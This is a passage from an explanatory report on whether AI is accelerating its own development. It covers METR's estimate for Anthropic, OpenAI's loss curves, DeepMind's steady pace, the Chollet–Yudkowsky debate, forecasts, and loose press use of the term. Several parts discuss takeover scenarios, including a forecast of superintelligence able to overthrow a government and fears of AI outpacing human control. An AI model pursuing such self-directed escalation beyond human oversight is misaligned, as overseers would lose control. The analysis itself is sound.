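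Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed, but outsiders still have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

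A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in the fall that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's reviewers judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but they agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

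### How much help would a doubling take?

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra's reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. AI research speeds up only the software, so software progress has to run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for doubt about the size of the speedup, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
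2. Better software takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two are about equally important, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the same speed takes more labor than it did at the start, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models. Such reports are unreliable, so the agreement is weak support.

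Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 per researcher, based on the second quarter of 2026, fits less well. By the same steps in reverse, a gain of 2.5 would make software progress about 1.6 times as fast and total progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Kwa counted only the help from coding agents, and Anthropic's engineers were producing several times as much code by the third quarter, so AI's contribution may have grown a lot since. But METR's doubling is an average over the whole year from October 2025. Either AI was helping far more in the spring than Kwa's calculation suggests, or something else caused much of the faster progress in the first half of that year.

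One possible explanation is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that the best models' rate of progress had roughly doubled once before, in mid-to-late 2024. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, which had just introduced models trained this way to reason at length. The rate of progress of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later.

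Epoch AI also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. Progress on three of the four capability measures it examined sped up at about that time. The exception allows models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

This is a serious rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause, and kept up the faster rate afterwards. So Anthropic's faster rate lasting a year does not show that AI caused it. The rival explanation would also account for why the acceleration looks smaller when METR counts every developer. METR's staff agree that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. They think AI has since become the main cause, but Anthropic redacted their reasons.

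The shape of the rise is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see the jump and no other change, but thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. A jump plus a milder acceleration remains possible.

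### OpenAI: more agents, and a sudden fall in loss

OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though researchers had more compute.

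*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November, estimates that in October agents working without help completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents managed 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the coding for inference, the software that runs finished models. People still often had to steer agents on longer tasks, intervening at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the six months before the September post.

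OpenAI does not expect its overall progress to keep up with these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit the pace. At Anthropic, human review became a similar bottleneck when engineers began to produce far more code.

The most striking sign of faster progress at OpenAI is a faster fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any post-training. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 (2022), all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Given the usual relationship between compute and loss, one would expect the fall to slow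 down.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models became useful seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more text before they answer.

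The sudden fall also has an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, then quickly train several larger models on chips it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about that time as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account, the sudden fall made up for the delay, and the loss should go back to falling slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. This should be the default explanation until there is more data, because it fits what was publicly known about the company and requires no new cause.

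### Google DeepMind: no significant speed-up

Google DeepMind has made the strongest case against a general acceleration. The company reported in October that AI was writing most of its production code, but that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment in the organization.

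A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term broadly, to mean AI helping to build its successors.

The two statements could both be true. AI could be responsible for many of the gains while the overall pace stays the same, if each gain has become harder to find, as happened in the chip industry. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about newer work than the October report covered. Still, the report is better evidence about the pace because it included a measurement and his remark did not.

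AI writes most of the new code at both Anthropic and Google, but only Anthropic's progress appears to have accelerated much, so a high share of AI-written code may not mean that research is going much faster.

### Which claims does this evidence support?

AI plainly helps people build AI at all three companies. When an agent improves the code that trains the next model, or the tools that researchers use, the change stays in place for later rounds of development. If we treat a company and its models as one system, that system is making lasting changes to itself.

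There is good evidence that newer models are also better at this work. Successive Claude models did far better on the same speed-up test, and OpenAI's agents completed twice the share of two-to-four-hour tasks in October as in March, although researchers may have given them somewhat different tasks. This supports the claim that each changed system is better at making further improvements, at least for well-specified work. The evidence for a closed loop is weaker, because people and additional chips also contributed to every new model, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much the previous model's help contributed.

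The most important claim in the argument for a fast takeoff is that each round of improvement comes faster, or gains more, than the last. The evidence here comes from three companies. One estimate suggests a doubling at the first, though the plausible range starts at 1.3 times. Loss fell sharply at the second, but there is a good alternative explanation. The pace at the third has been steady.

### Why one doubling need not lead to another

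METR's estimate compares one average rate of progress with another, so it cannot show whether progress was still speeding up within the past year. Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by 15 points a year and rose by 29 in the past year, as the estimate roughly implies. Those figures are consistent with a rise next year of 29 points again, of 58 if the pace doubles again, or of 20 if the extra speed wears off.

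If ideas keep getting harder to find, a one-time gain in productivity speeds up progress only temporarily, even if the gain itself lasts. In the earlier example, r is 1.5, so efficiency doubles every 8 months while research effort doubles every 12. For efficiency to double every 4 months, effort has to double every 6. If the number of human researchers still doubles every 12 months, AI has to double the output of each researcher every year to sustain that pace. If AI made everyone ten times as productive and then stopped getting more helpful, progress would speed up sharply and then gradually slow to its old rate.

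Believers in a fast takeoff can draw their best point from the same reasoning. If AI caused the doubling and has sustained it for months, its contribution must have been growing all that time. METR's staff also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

For the pace to double again, AI's contribution would have to grow even faster. By Cotra's first two steps, with software and compute equally important, doubling the original rate of total progress requires software progress to be three times as fast as it was, and quadrupling it requires software progress to be seven times as fast. Squaring the software figures gives 9 times the original labor for the first doubling and 49 times for the second, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. More compute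 for experiments, or AI that chose better experiments, would reduce the second figure. Otherwise, the second doubling requires AI to add about five times as much labor as the first did.

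## Why do informed people still disagree about a fast takeoff?

Nobody knows whether AI will double the pace of its own development a second time, and people who follow the field closely give very different odds. Some doubt that an AI could raise its own intelligence very far. Others accept that it could, but doubt that today's methods will make this possible soon.

### Can intelligence grow on its own?

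François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, argued against the self-improvement loop in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In his view, intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and is not a quantity in the brain that someone could simply increase. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without other people never acquire language. He also argues that most human ability is in books, tools and institutions, so civilization has been improving itself for a long time, and a better brain would not change the pace much.

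Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but not that it needs a lot. He argues that an AI would hardly be slowed down if it took three days to learn to use an octopus's body. His main example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which started with no records of human games and surpassed all human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for three days.

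The example shows that an AI can sometimes do without human culture. But Go is an unusually easy case, because a program can play millions of games and the rules determine who won. Today's language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Chollet's view better. Still, they absorbed it in months, and every copy of a model starts with what that model learned, while people must teach each child from the beginning.

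Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives

probability of heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

A rule that estimates the chance of heads from past flips gives about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73 percent. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails alternated. The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past has no connection with the future, and none of these methods would help in those worlds. We don't live in one, so the theorem doesn't rule out an AI that is better than people at nearly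 everything.

Chollet also argues that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all very similar, and that Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. He adds that even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but this doesn't show that people can't.

Chollet's best evidence comes from science, which he considers the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. He argued that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, even though science had far more knowledge and better tools in the later period. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hamper a single AI. He gave little support for this. If ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, that would explain the same facts and would affect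 an AI too. But steady progress from growing effort doesn't show that a self-improvement loop would fade, because chip research also needed ever more effort and its r was still about 5.

Finally, Chollet pointed out that feedback loops are common. Better robots build better robots, and empires use their armies to conquer more land and raise larger armies. These loops don't explode, because some other part of the system holds them back. Yudkowsky replied that intelligent agents find ways around such bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially. But he guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast, partly because they would still have to wait for experiments.

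That guess is close to the 32-fold speedup that the earlier formula gives when σ is 1. The two men's dispute about the nature of intelligence has become a question of how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists can at least try to measure.

### Does skill at checkable work carry over?

AI has advanced extremely fast on tasks with checkable answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) use checkable tasks, so people who rely on them may think RSI is closer than it is. Kapoor and his colleagues cite the experiment in which researchers rejected both of the agents' NeurIPS papers, and they plan to repeat such tests as models improve.

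The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had a similar view until recently. For a year and a half, he had argued that models were less useful than they looked because they could not learn on the job. In early 2026, he still would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains what changed his mind. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the fall of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics.

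Ord objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is often valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes its models better, so it could benefit enormously from agents that keep trying combinations of known ideas. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because its main ingredient was already known.

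Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) answers an objection from Cindy Wu, who wrote that much of the work of building AI is turning vague goals into scores that a system can't cheat on. Patel replies that good scores already exist, such as pretraining loss and how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that methods that improve one score also tend to help elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

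Wu also argued that better AI needs better data, which someone has to design. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in other fields. If so, an AI that was good only at AI research could still produce models that are better at many other things.

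Patel makes a good case that a narrow skill could have broad effects, but his claim that the scores already exist is weaker. An agent told only to reduce pretraining loss would have had no reason to develop OpenAI's o3, which was much more capable than GPT-4o at about the same loss. Somebody had to decide that long reasoning was worth training for. Such decisions may be rare enough that a few people could make them while agents do the rest, which would still allow a large speedup.

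Checkable answers don't guarantee success either. OpenAI's agents failed at most of their inference coding, even though a model's speed is fairly easy to measure.

### Would institutions slow the takeoff or only its effects?

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organizations, more than AI's abilities, will set the pace of social change. This develops the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it calls "normal" technologies even though they changed the world. AI may find promising drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how to make trials faster, rather than assume that superintelligence will remove the obstacle or that nothing can change it.

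This is a good argument against expecting AI to cure most diseases soon after a takeoff, but a weaker one against the takeoff itself, because an AI company doesn't need a clinical trial to adopt a better way of filtering data. AI could match the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel predicts, while hospitals look much the same that year, as Kapoor and colleagues expect. Institutions would slow the self-improvement loop only where it depends on them, such as when a company needs permission to build data centers or a government review before release.

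### How soon, and how steep?

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded in November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to Patel's summary, they disagree mainly about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the probability at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent.

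In the debate, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion within the next three years that improves AI by many factors of ten before it fizzles out. He loosely described the result as ten years of progress in six months, and said that the evidence doesn't justify more confidence. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil is the sceptic in this debate, but he does not give a fast takeoff low odds. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, ten years of progress happens in one year only about 20 percent of the time, even though the simulations begin with AI that can replace every researcher. Erdil's estimate also has to account for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive within three years.

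Kokotajlo is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. It describes how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so the title was not the firm prediction that readers often took it for.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* bases the scenario's speed on a simple calculation. In March 2027 a "superhuman coder" arrives, an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The next milestone is an AI that matches the best human researcher. The forecast gives a 15 percent chance that the two arrive together. Otherwise, getting from the first to the second would take people working without AI about four years of software research,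 with a range of 1.5 to 10 years. The superhuman coder makes progress on algorithms five times as fast, which cuts the four years to less than ten months and the range to between about four months and two years.

So far, progress has mostly been slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted that the best score on one version of SWE-bench would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5. AI also contributed less to research than predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

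The group's forecasts have moved in both directions since then. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the original scenario had. By April 2026, faster progress in coding had moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

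The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from the report that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, a speedup that is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it entirely than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

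A surprise that large suggests that either Lifland and colleagues' model or METR's estimate is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues mostly blame their model. But METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, which would remove much of the surprise, and outsiders can't see METR's main reasons for crediting AI. Lifland and colleagues' forecast doesn't depend entirely on further acceleration, though. One of their methods extends the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments and still reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. Another, which extrapolates how much help researchers say they get from AI, gives mid-2028.

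Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 percent likely and worries that some people are overreacting (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). Christiano's latest forecast is more alarming. Patel summarizes it as a one in three chance that, within a year, there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

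These forecasts are about different events, and Christiano's and Lifland and colleagues' assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| Forecaster | Event | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | Within a year | 1 in 3 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Likely |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
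| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion, with AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years | Expected |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expected |
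| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |

Lifland and colleagues are much closer to Mowshowitz than their headlines make them seem. Christiano's forecast is hard to reconcile with his 2018 prediction that the world economy would double within four years before it doubled within one. The economy is growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, the prediction can come true only if the economy takes years to catch up with the AI, much as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

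In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used *Import AI 477* to publish a lecture given at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting, and wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026). This claim doesn't fit in the table because it describes the present and gives no date by which it could turn out to be wrong.

### Companies and universities

Public forecasters are a small and unusual group. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 other AI researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

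Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk from AI worse. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six researchers feared that whoever automated research first would gain too much power, and six feared that people would lose their jobs or their relevance.

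Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, though one professor saw no such obstacles.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. A company researcher had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot. Sceptics noted that companies need to impress investors, and some company researchers acknowledged that believers are more likely to join these companies. Both groups therefore have reasons to favour their own view, but neither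 explanation shows who is right.

The study can't show how common these views are. Only about one in seven of the people invited took part, and Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on the subject or thought hard about it, partly through contacts at an AI safety program. The reasons participants gave are more useful. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. The NeurIPS test had much the same result in 2026.

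### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements are about measurable facts. AI companies could use their own records to work out how much of their progress came from raising a known score and how much from deciding to pursue something new. That would do much to settle Patel's disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues. Repeated tests of open-ended research would show whether the gap is closing. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about a fact, because they are forecasting the same event by the same date. The answer depends on how long returns to research would hold up with a fixed stock of chips, which present data can't determine.

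Other disagreements are mostly about definitions. Clark says the singularity has begun and Anthropic says RSI has not, but Clark means rapid change that is already visible, while the company means AI that designs its successor without any human help. Field and colleagues told participants that an intelligence explosion results in "exponential growth in AI capabilities", but effective compute has grown exponentially for years with people doing most of the work. Chollet's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence is also partly about definitions. Yudkowsky replied that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that Chollet could call that gap whatever he liked.

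## How did companies and the press come to use the term loosely?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the writer Nate Silver that self-improving AI was "really scary" and that his company wasn't pursuing it. *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement* quotes the passage from Silver's 2024 book, which defines self-improvement as training an AI to make a better AI. By September 2026, OpenAI was publicly discussing how to reach "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) safely. In those two years, the term spread from specialist discussions to headlines and took on several meanings.

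### Two remarks from the summer of 2025

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". As evidence, he said that some scientists reported being two or three times as productive with AI, and that existing tools would help researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but added that it was not the same as an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code".

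Altman was fairly careful about the present but less careful about the future. His larva metaphor implies that AI that helps researchers will grow into AI that replaces them, because a larva normally grows into an adult. People disagree about whether that will happen.

IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* reported the post under a headline in which Altman says that AI "Is Already Rewriting Its Own Code". According to the article's first sentence, AI now does this "independently". This opening is the opposite of what Altman wrote, and the article quotes his disclaimer only many paragraphs later.

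Kahn's *Past the event horizon?* (2025) reported the disclaimer accurately, but then offered the Darwin Gödel Machine as evidence that Altman might be right. That system rewrites only a coding agent's scaffold, whereas Altman was writing about researchers who use AI to develop new models. The experiment supports a different claim, although both are called recursive self-improvement.

Mark Zuckerberg's claim is harder to check. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter he signed in July 2025, begins with "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and calls the improvement slow but "undeniable". The letter has no example, figure or definition, so the claim would be true whether an agent had tidied up its own instructions or a model had designed most of its successor. Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, thought the claim could be a fib, "a very generous reading of a situation", or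 a sign of a huge advance.

### The phrase becomes common

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal legislation. It reports "early signs" of RSI in today's systems and explains the term as AI development that is "itself accelerated by AI". Two days later, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, and the term "erupted on social media", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

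That article lists OpenAI among the organizations that took advantage of the sudden attention, but OpenAI's proposal came out before Anthropic's report. Sakana AI, which had helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, did join in by launching an RSI Lab. The technology analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large seed rounds (start-ups' first major funding) had gone to companies working on recursive self-improvement.

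By September, even a modest step in automating research could make headlines as self-improvement. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains this accurately in its first paragraph, but its headline doesn't indicate that people were still directing the work.

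### The competing definitions

Leading companies define RSI differently, the Associated Press reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026). Some count any AI contribution to improving models, while others count only AI that does the work fully autonomously. The outside experts in the article disagree in the same way. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of RSI had been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the autonomous kind, in which AI designs the next version of itself, then the one after that.

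OpenAI has used both senses of the term. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, equates RSI with "fully automated AI R&D". In the company's June 2026 proposal, the term requires only that AI speed up AI development.

| What counts as RSI | Who uses it this way | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up the development of AI | OpenAI's 2026 proposal, Thickstun | Yes |
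| An agent edits its own code or instructions and keeps the changes | Much of the coverage of the Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, in experiments |
| AI designs and builds its successor without people | Anthropic, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | No |

Journalists often weaken Anthropic's definition without saying so. The definition requires an AI that can design and develop its successor "fully autonomously". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* instead describes AI that works "with little human input". Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) describes AI that works "without humans driving each step".

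These seemingly minor changes could move the date by years. Suppose people at a company choose the research goals and judge the results, while AI does everything in between. This would qualify under Nolan's wording, because nobody is driving each step, but not under Anthropic's.

### From "80 percent of the code" to "building itself"

The most common slide in the summer of 2026 began with Anthropic's figure for code. It has four steps:

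1. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May.
2. So Claude does most of the work of building Claude.
3. So Claude is building itself.
4. So AI will soon build itself without people.

Step 1 is a measurement, and none of the other steps follows from it. Some of the code has nothing to do with training models, such as the hundreds of fixes that made Anthropic's services more reliable. Writing code is also only one part of building a model, and people still decided what most of the code was for. Step 3 omits those people, and step 4 turns a description of the present into a forecast.

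Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic as "teaching its AI to build itself" in one sentence and gives the 80 percent figure in the next. The claims in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* get stronger as the article goes on. The headline describes AI as helping, while the first sentence describes it as soon able to advance itself "without human involvement" and attributes this to Anthropic's report. The last paragraph begins, "AI that builds itself is on the horizon".

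Anthropic wrote that RSI is "not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". This warning is about institutions and includes no date. For example, if governments would need until 2040 to prepare, the statement would be true if RSI came in 2035.

The report also describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls but today's AI spreads through the economy. In the second, AI does much more of the research while people keep setting its direction and judging its results. AI builds its own successors only in the third. Anthropic thought the evidence pointed to the second, but most headlines were about the third.

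Anthropic is partly to blame for the loose use of the term. It chose the title *When AI builds itself* and put the eightfold rise in code near the top, long before the warning that this figure overstates the gain in productivity. Jack Clark told Axios that the company wanted to "socialize the concept", and it succeeded, but the concept spread faster than its definition.

### What critics object to in the wording

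Heusser, a software consultant, argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI companies have changed the meaning of the term. In Yudkowsky's early work, it meant a machine inventing better and better algorithms for itself. Heusser says that people now mean an AI that gathers the data, sets up the training run and trains the next model. He accuses companies of equivocation, using a word in one sense while knowing that listeners will hear another, and compares this to the fraud for which Elizabeth Holmes went to prison.

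The term's meaning has shifted back towards Good's, but it goes too far to accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of deception, because both say openly what they mean. Anthropic gives its definition in the second paragraph of its report, and OpenAI gives its own in the sentence that introduces the term. It is fairer to criticize OpenAI for using one name for two very different things in two public documents.

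Heusser also points out that RSI is not recursive in the programmer's sense. A recursive function calls itself, often many times, then passes the results back up the chain of calls until it has an answer. An AI that repeatedly replaces itself with a better version is closer to what programmers call iteration. He is right about programming, but the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on this distinction.

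His more substantial objection is that an AI trained on the output of other AIs may get worse, like a photocopy of a photocopy. This has happened in experiments where models trained on unfiltered AI text. It is less of a problem when a reliable outside judge checks each answer.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. If it is a finished Claude model, it does not improve, because its weights stay the same while it works on its successor. If it is all of Anthropic, including the staff and chips, it does improve, but so does any company that uses its own products to make better ones. The phrase sounds remarkable mainly because readers imagine a model improving itself, while the evidence they hear is about a company improving.

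Genewein and colleagues' loose reading of "self" settles the question of wording but not Salvaggio's practical worry. A loop needs new information, and many copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. Salvaggio compares such a loop to a microphone too close to its own speaker, and cites the agents in the NeurIPS test, which kept going after their approach had failed. The comparison fits open-ended research better than work with a reliable outside score, where each experiment brings in new information.

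The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that more AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". That was a fair reading of the code figures in June. His argument applies less well to METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, because that estimate concerns how fast the models improve.

### The case for a broad definition

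People who want to regulate AI have good reason to prefer a loose definition, because a strict one might not be met until it is too late to act. Anthropic estimates that Claude led almost none of the company's research in February 2026 and about a quarter of it in August. A strict test of whether AI could build its successor without people would have missed this change, because the answer was "no" in both months.

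*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, applies this argument to OpenAI's framework. The framework gives two tests for RSI, and passing either one is enough:

- The company has a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- A model makes it possible to complete a whole generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The framework's example of a generation is the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, which would have to take just four weeks.

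The post argues that an AI better than the best human researchers is not an early warning. The second test also can't be met until very fast progress has gone on for months. If "several months" means six, AI will have advanced as much as it would in two and a half years at the 2024 pace before anyone can say that the company has crossed the line. The post rounds this up to three years and predicts that the pace will keep rising past fivefold in the meantime.

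A broad definition also fits the theory better, because a loop can accelerate while people are still involved. OpenAI's second test measures speed, so a company could pass it with people still choosing the research goals, though the framework calls this "fully automated" research.

If recursive self-improvement means any help from AI, then AI companies met the definition years ago, and announcing "early signs" of it in 2026 is no use as a warning. The broad sense is useful only with a number attached, such as the share of research that AI leads or how much faster progress has become.

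### Who benefits from which wording

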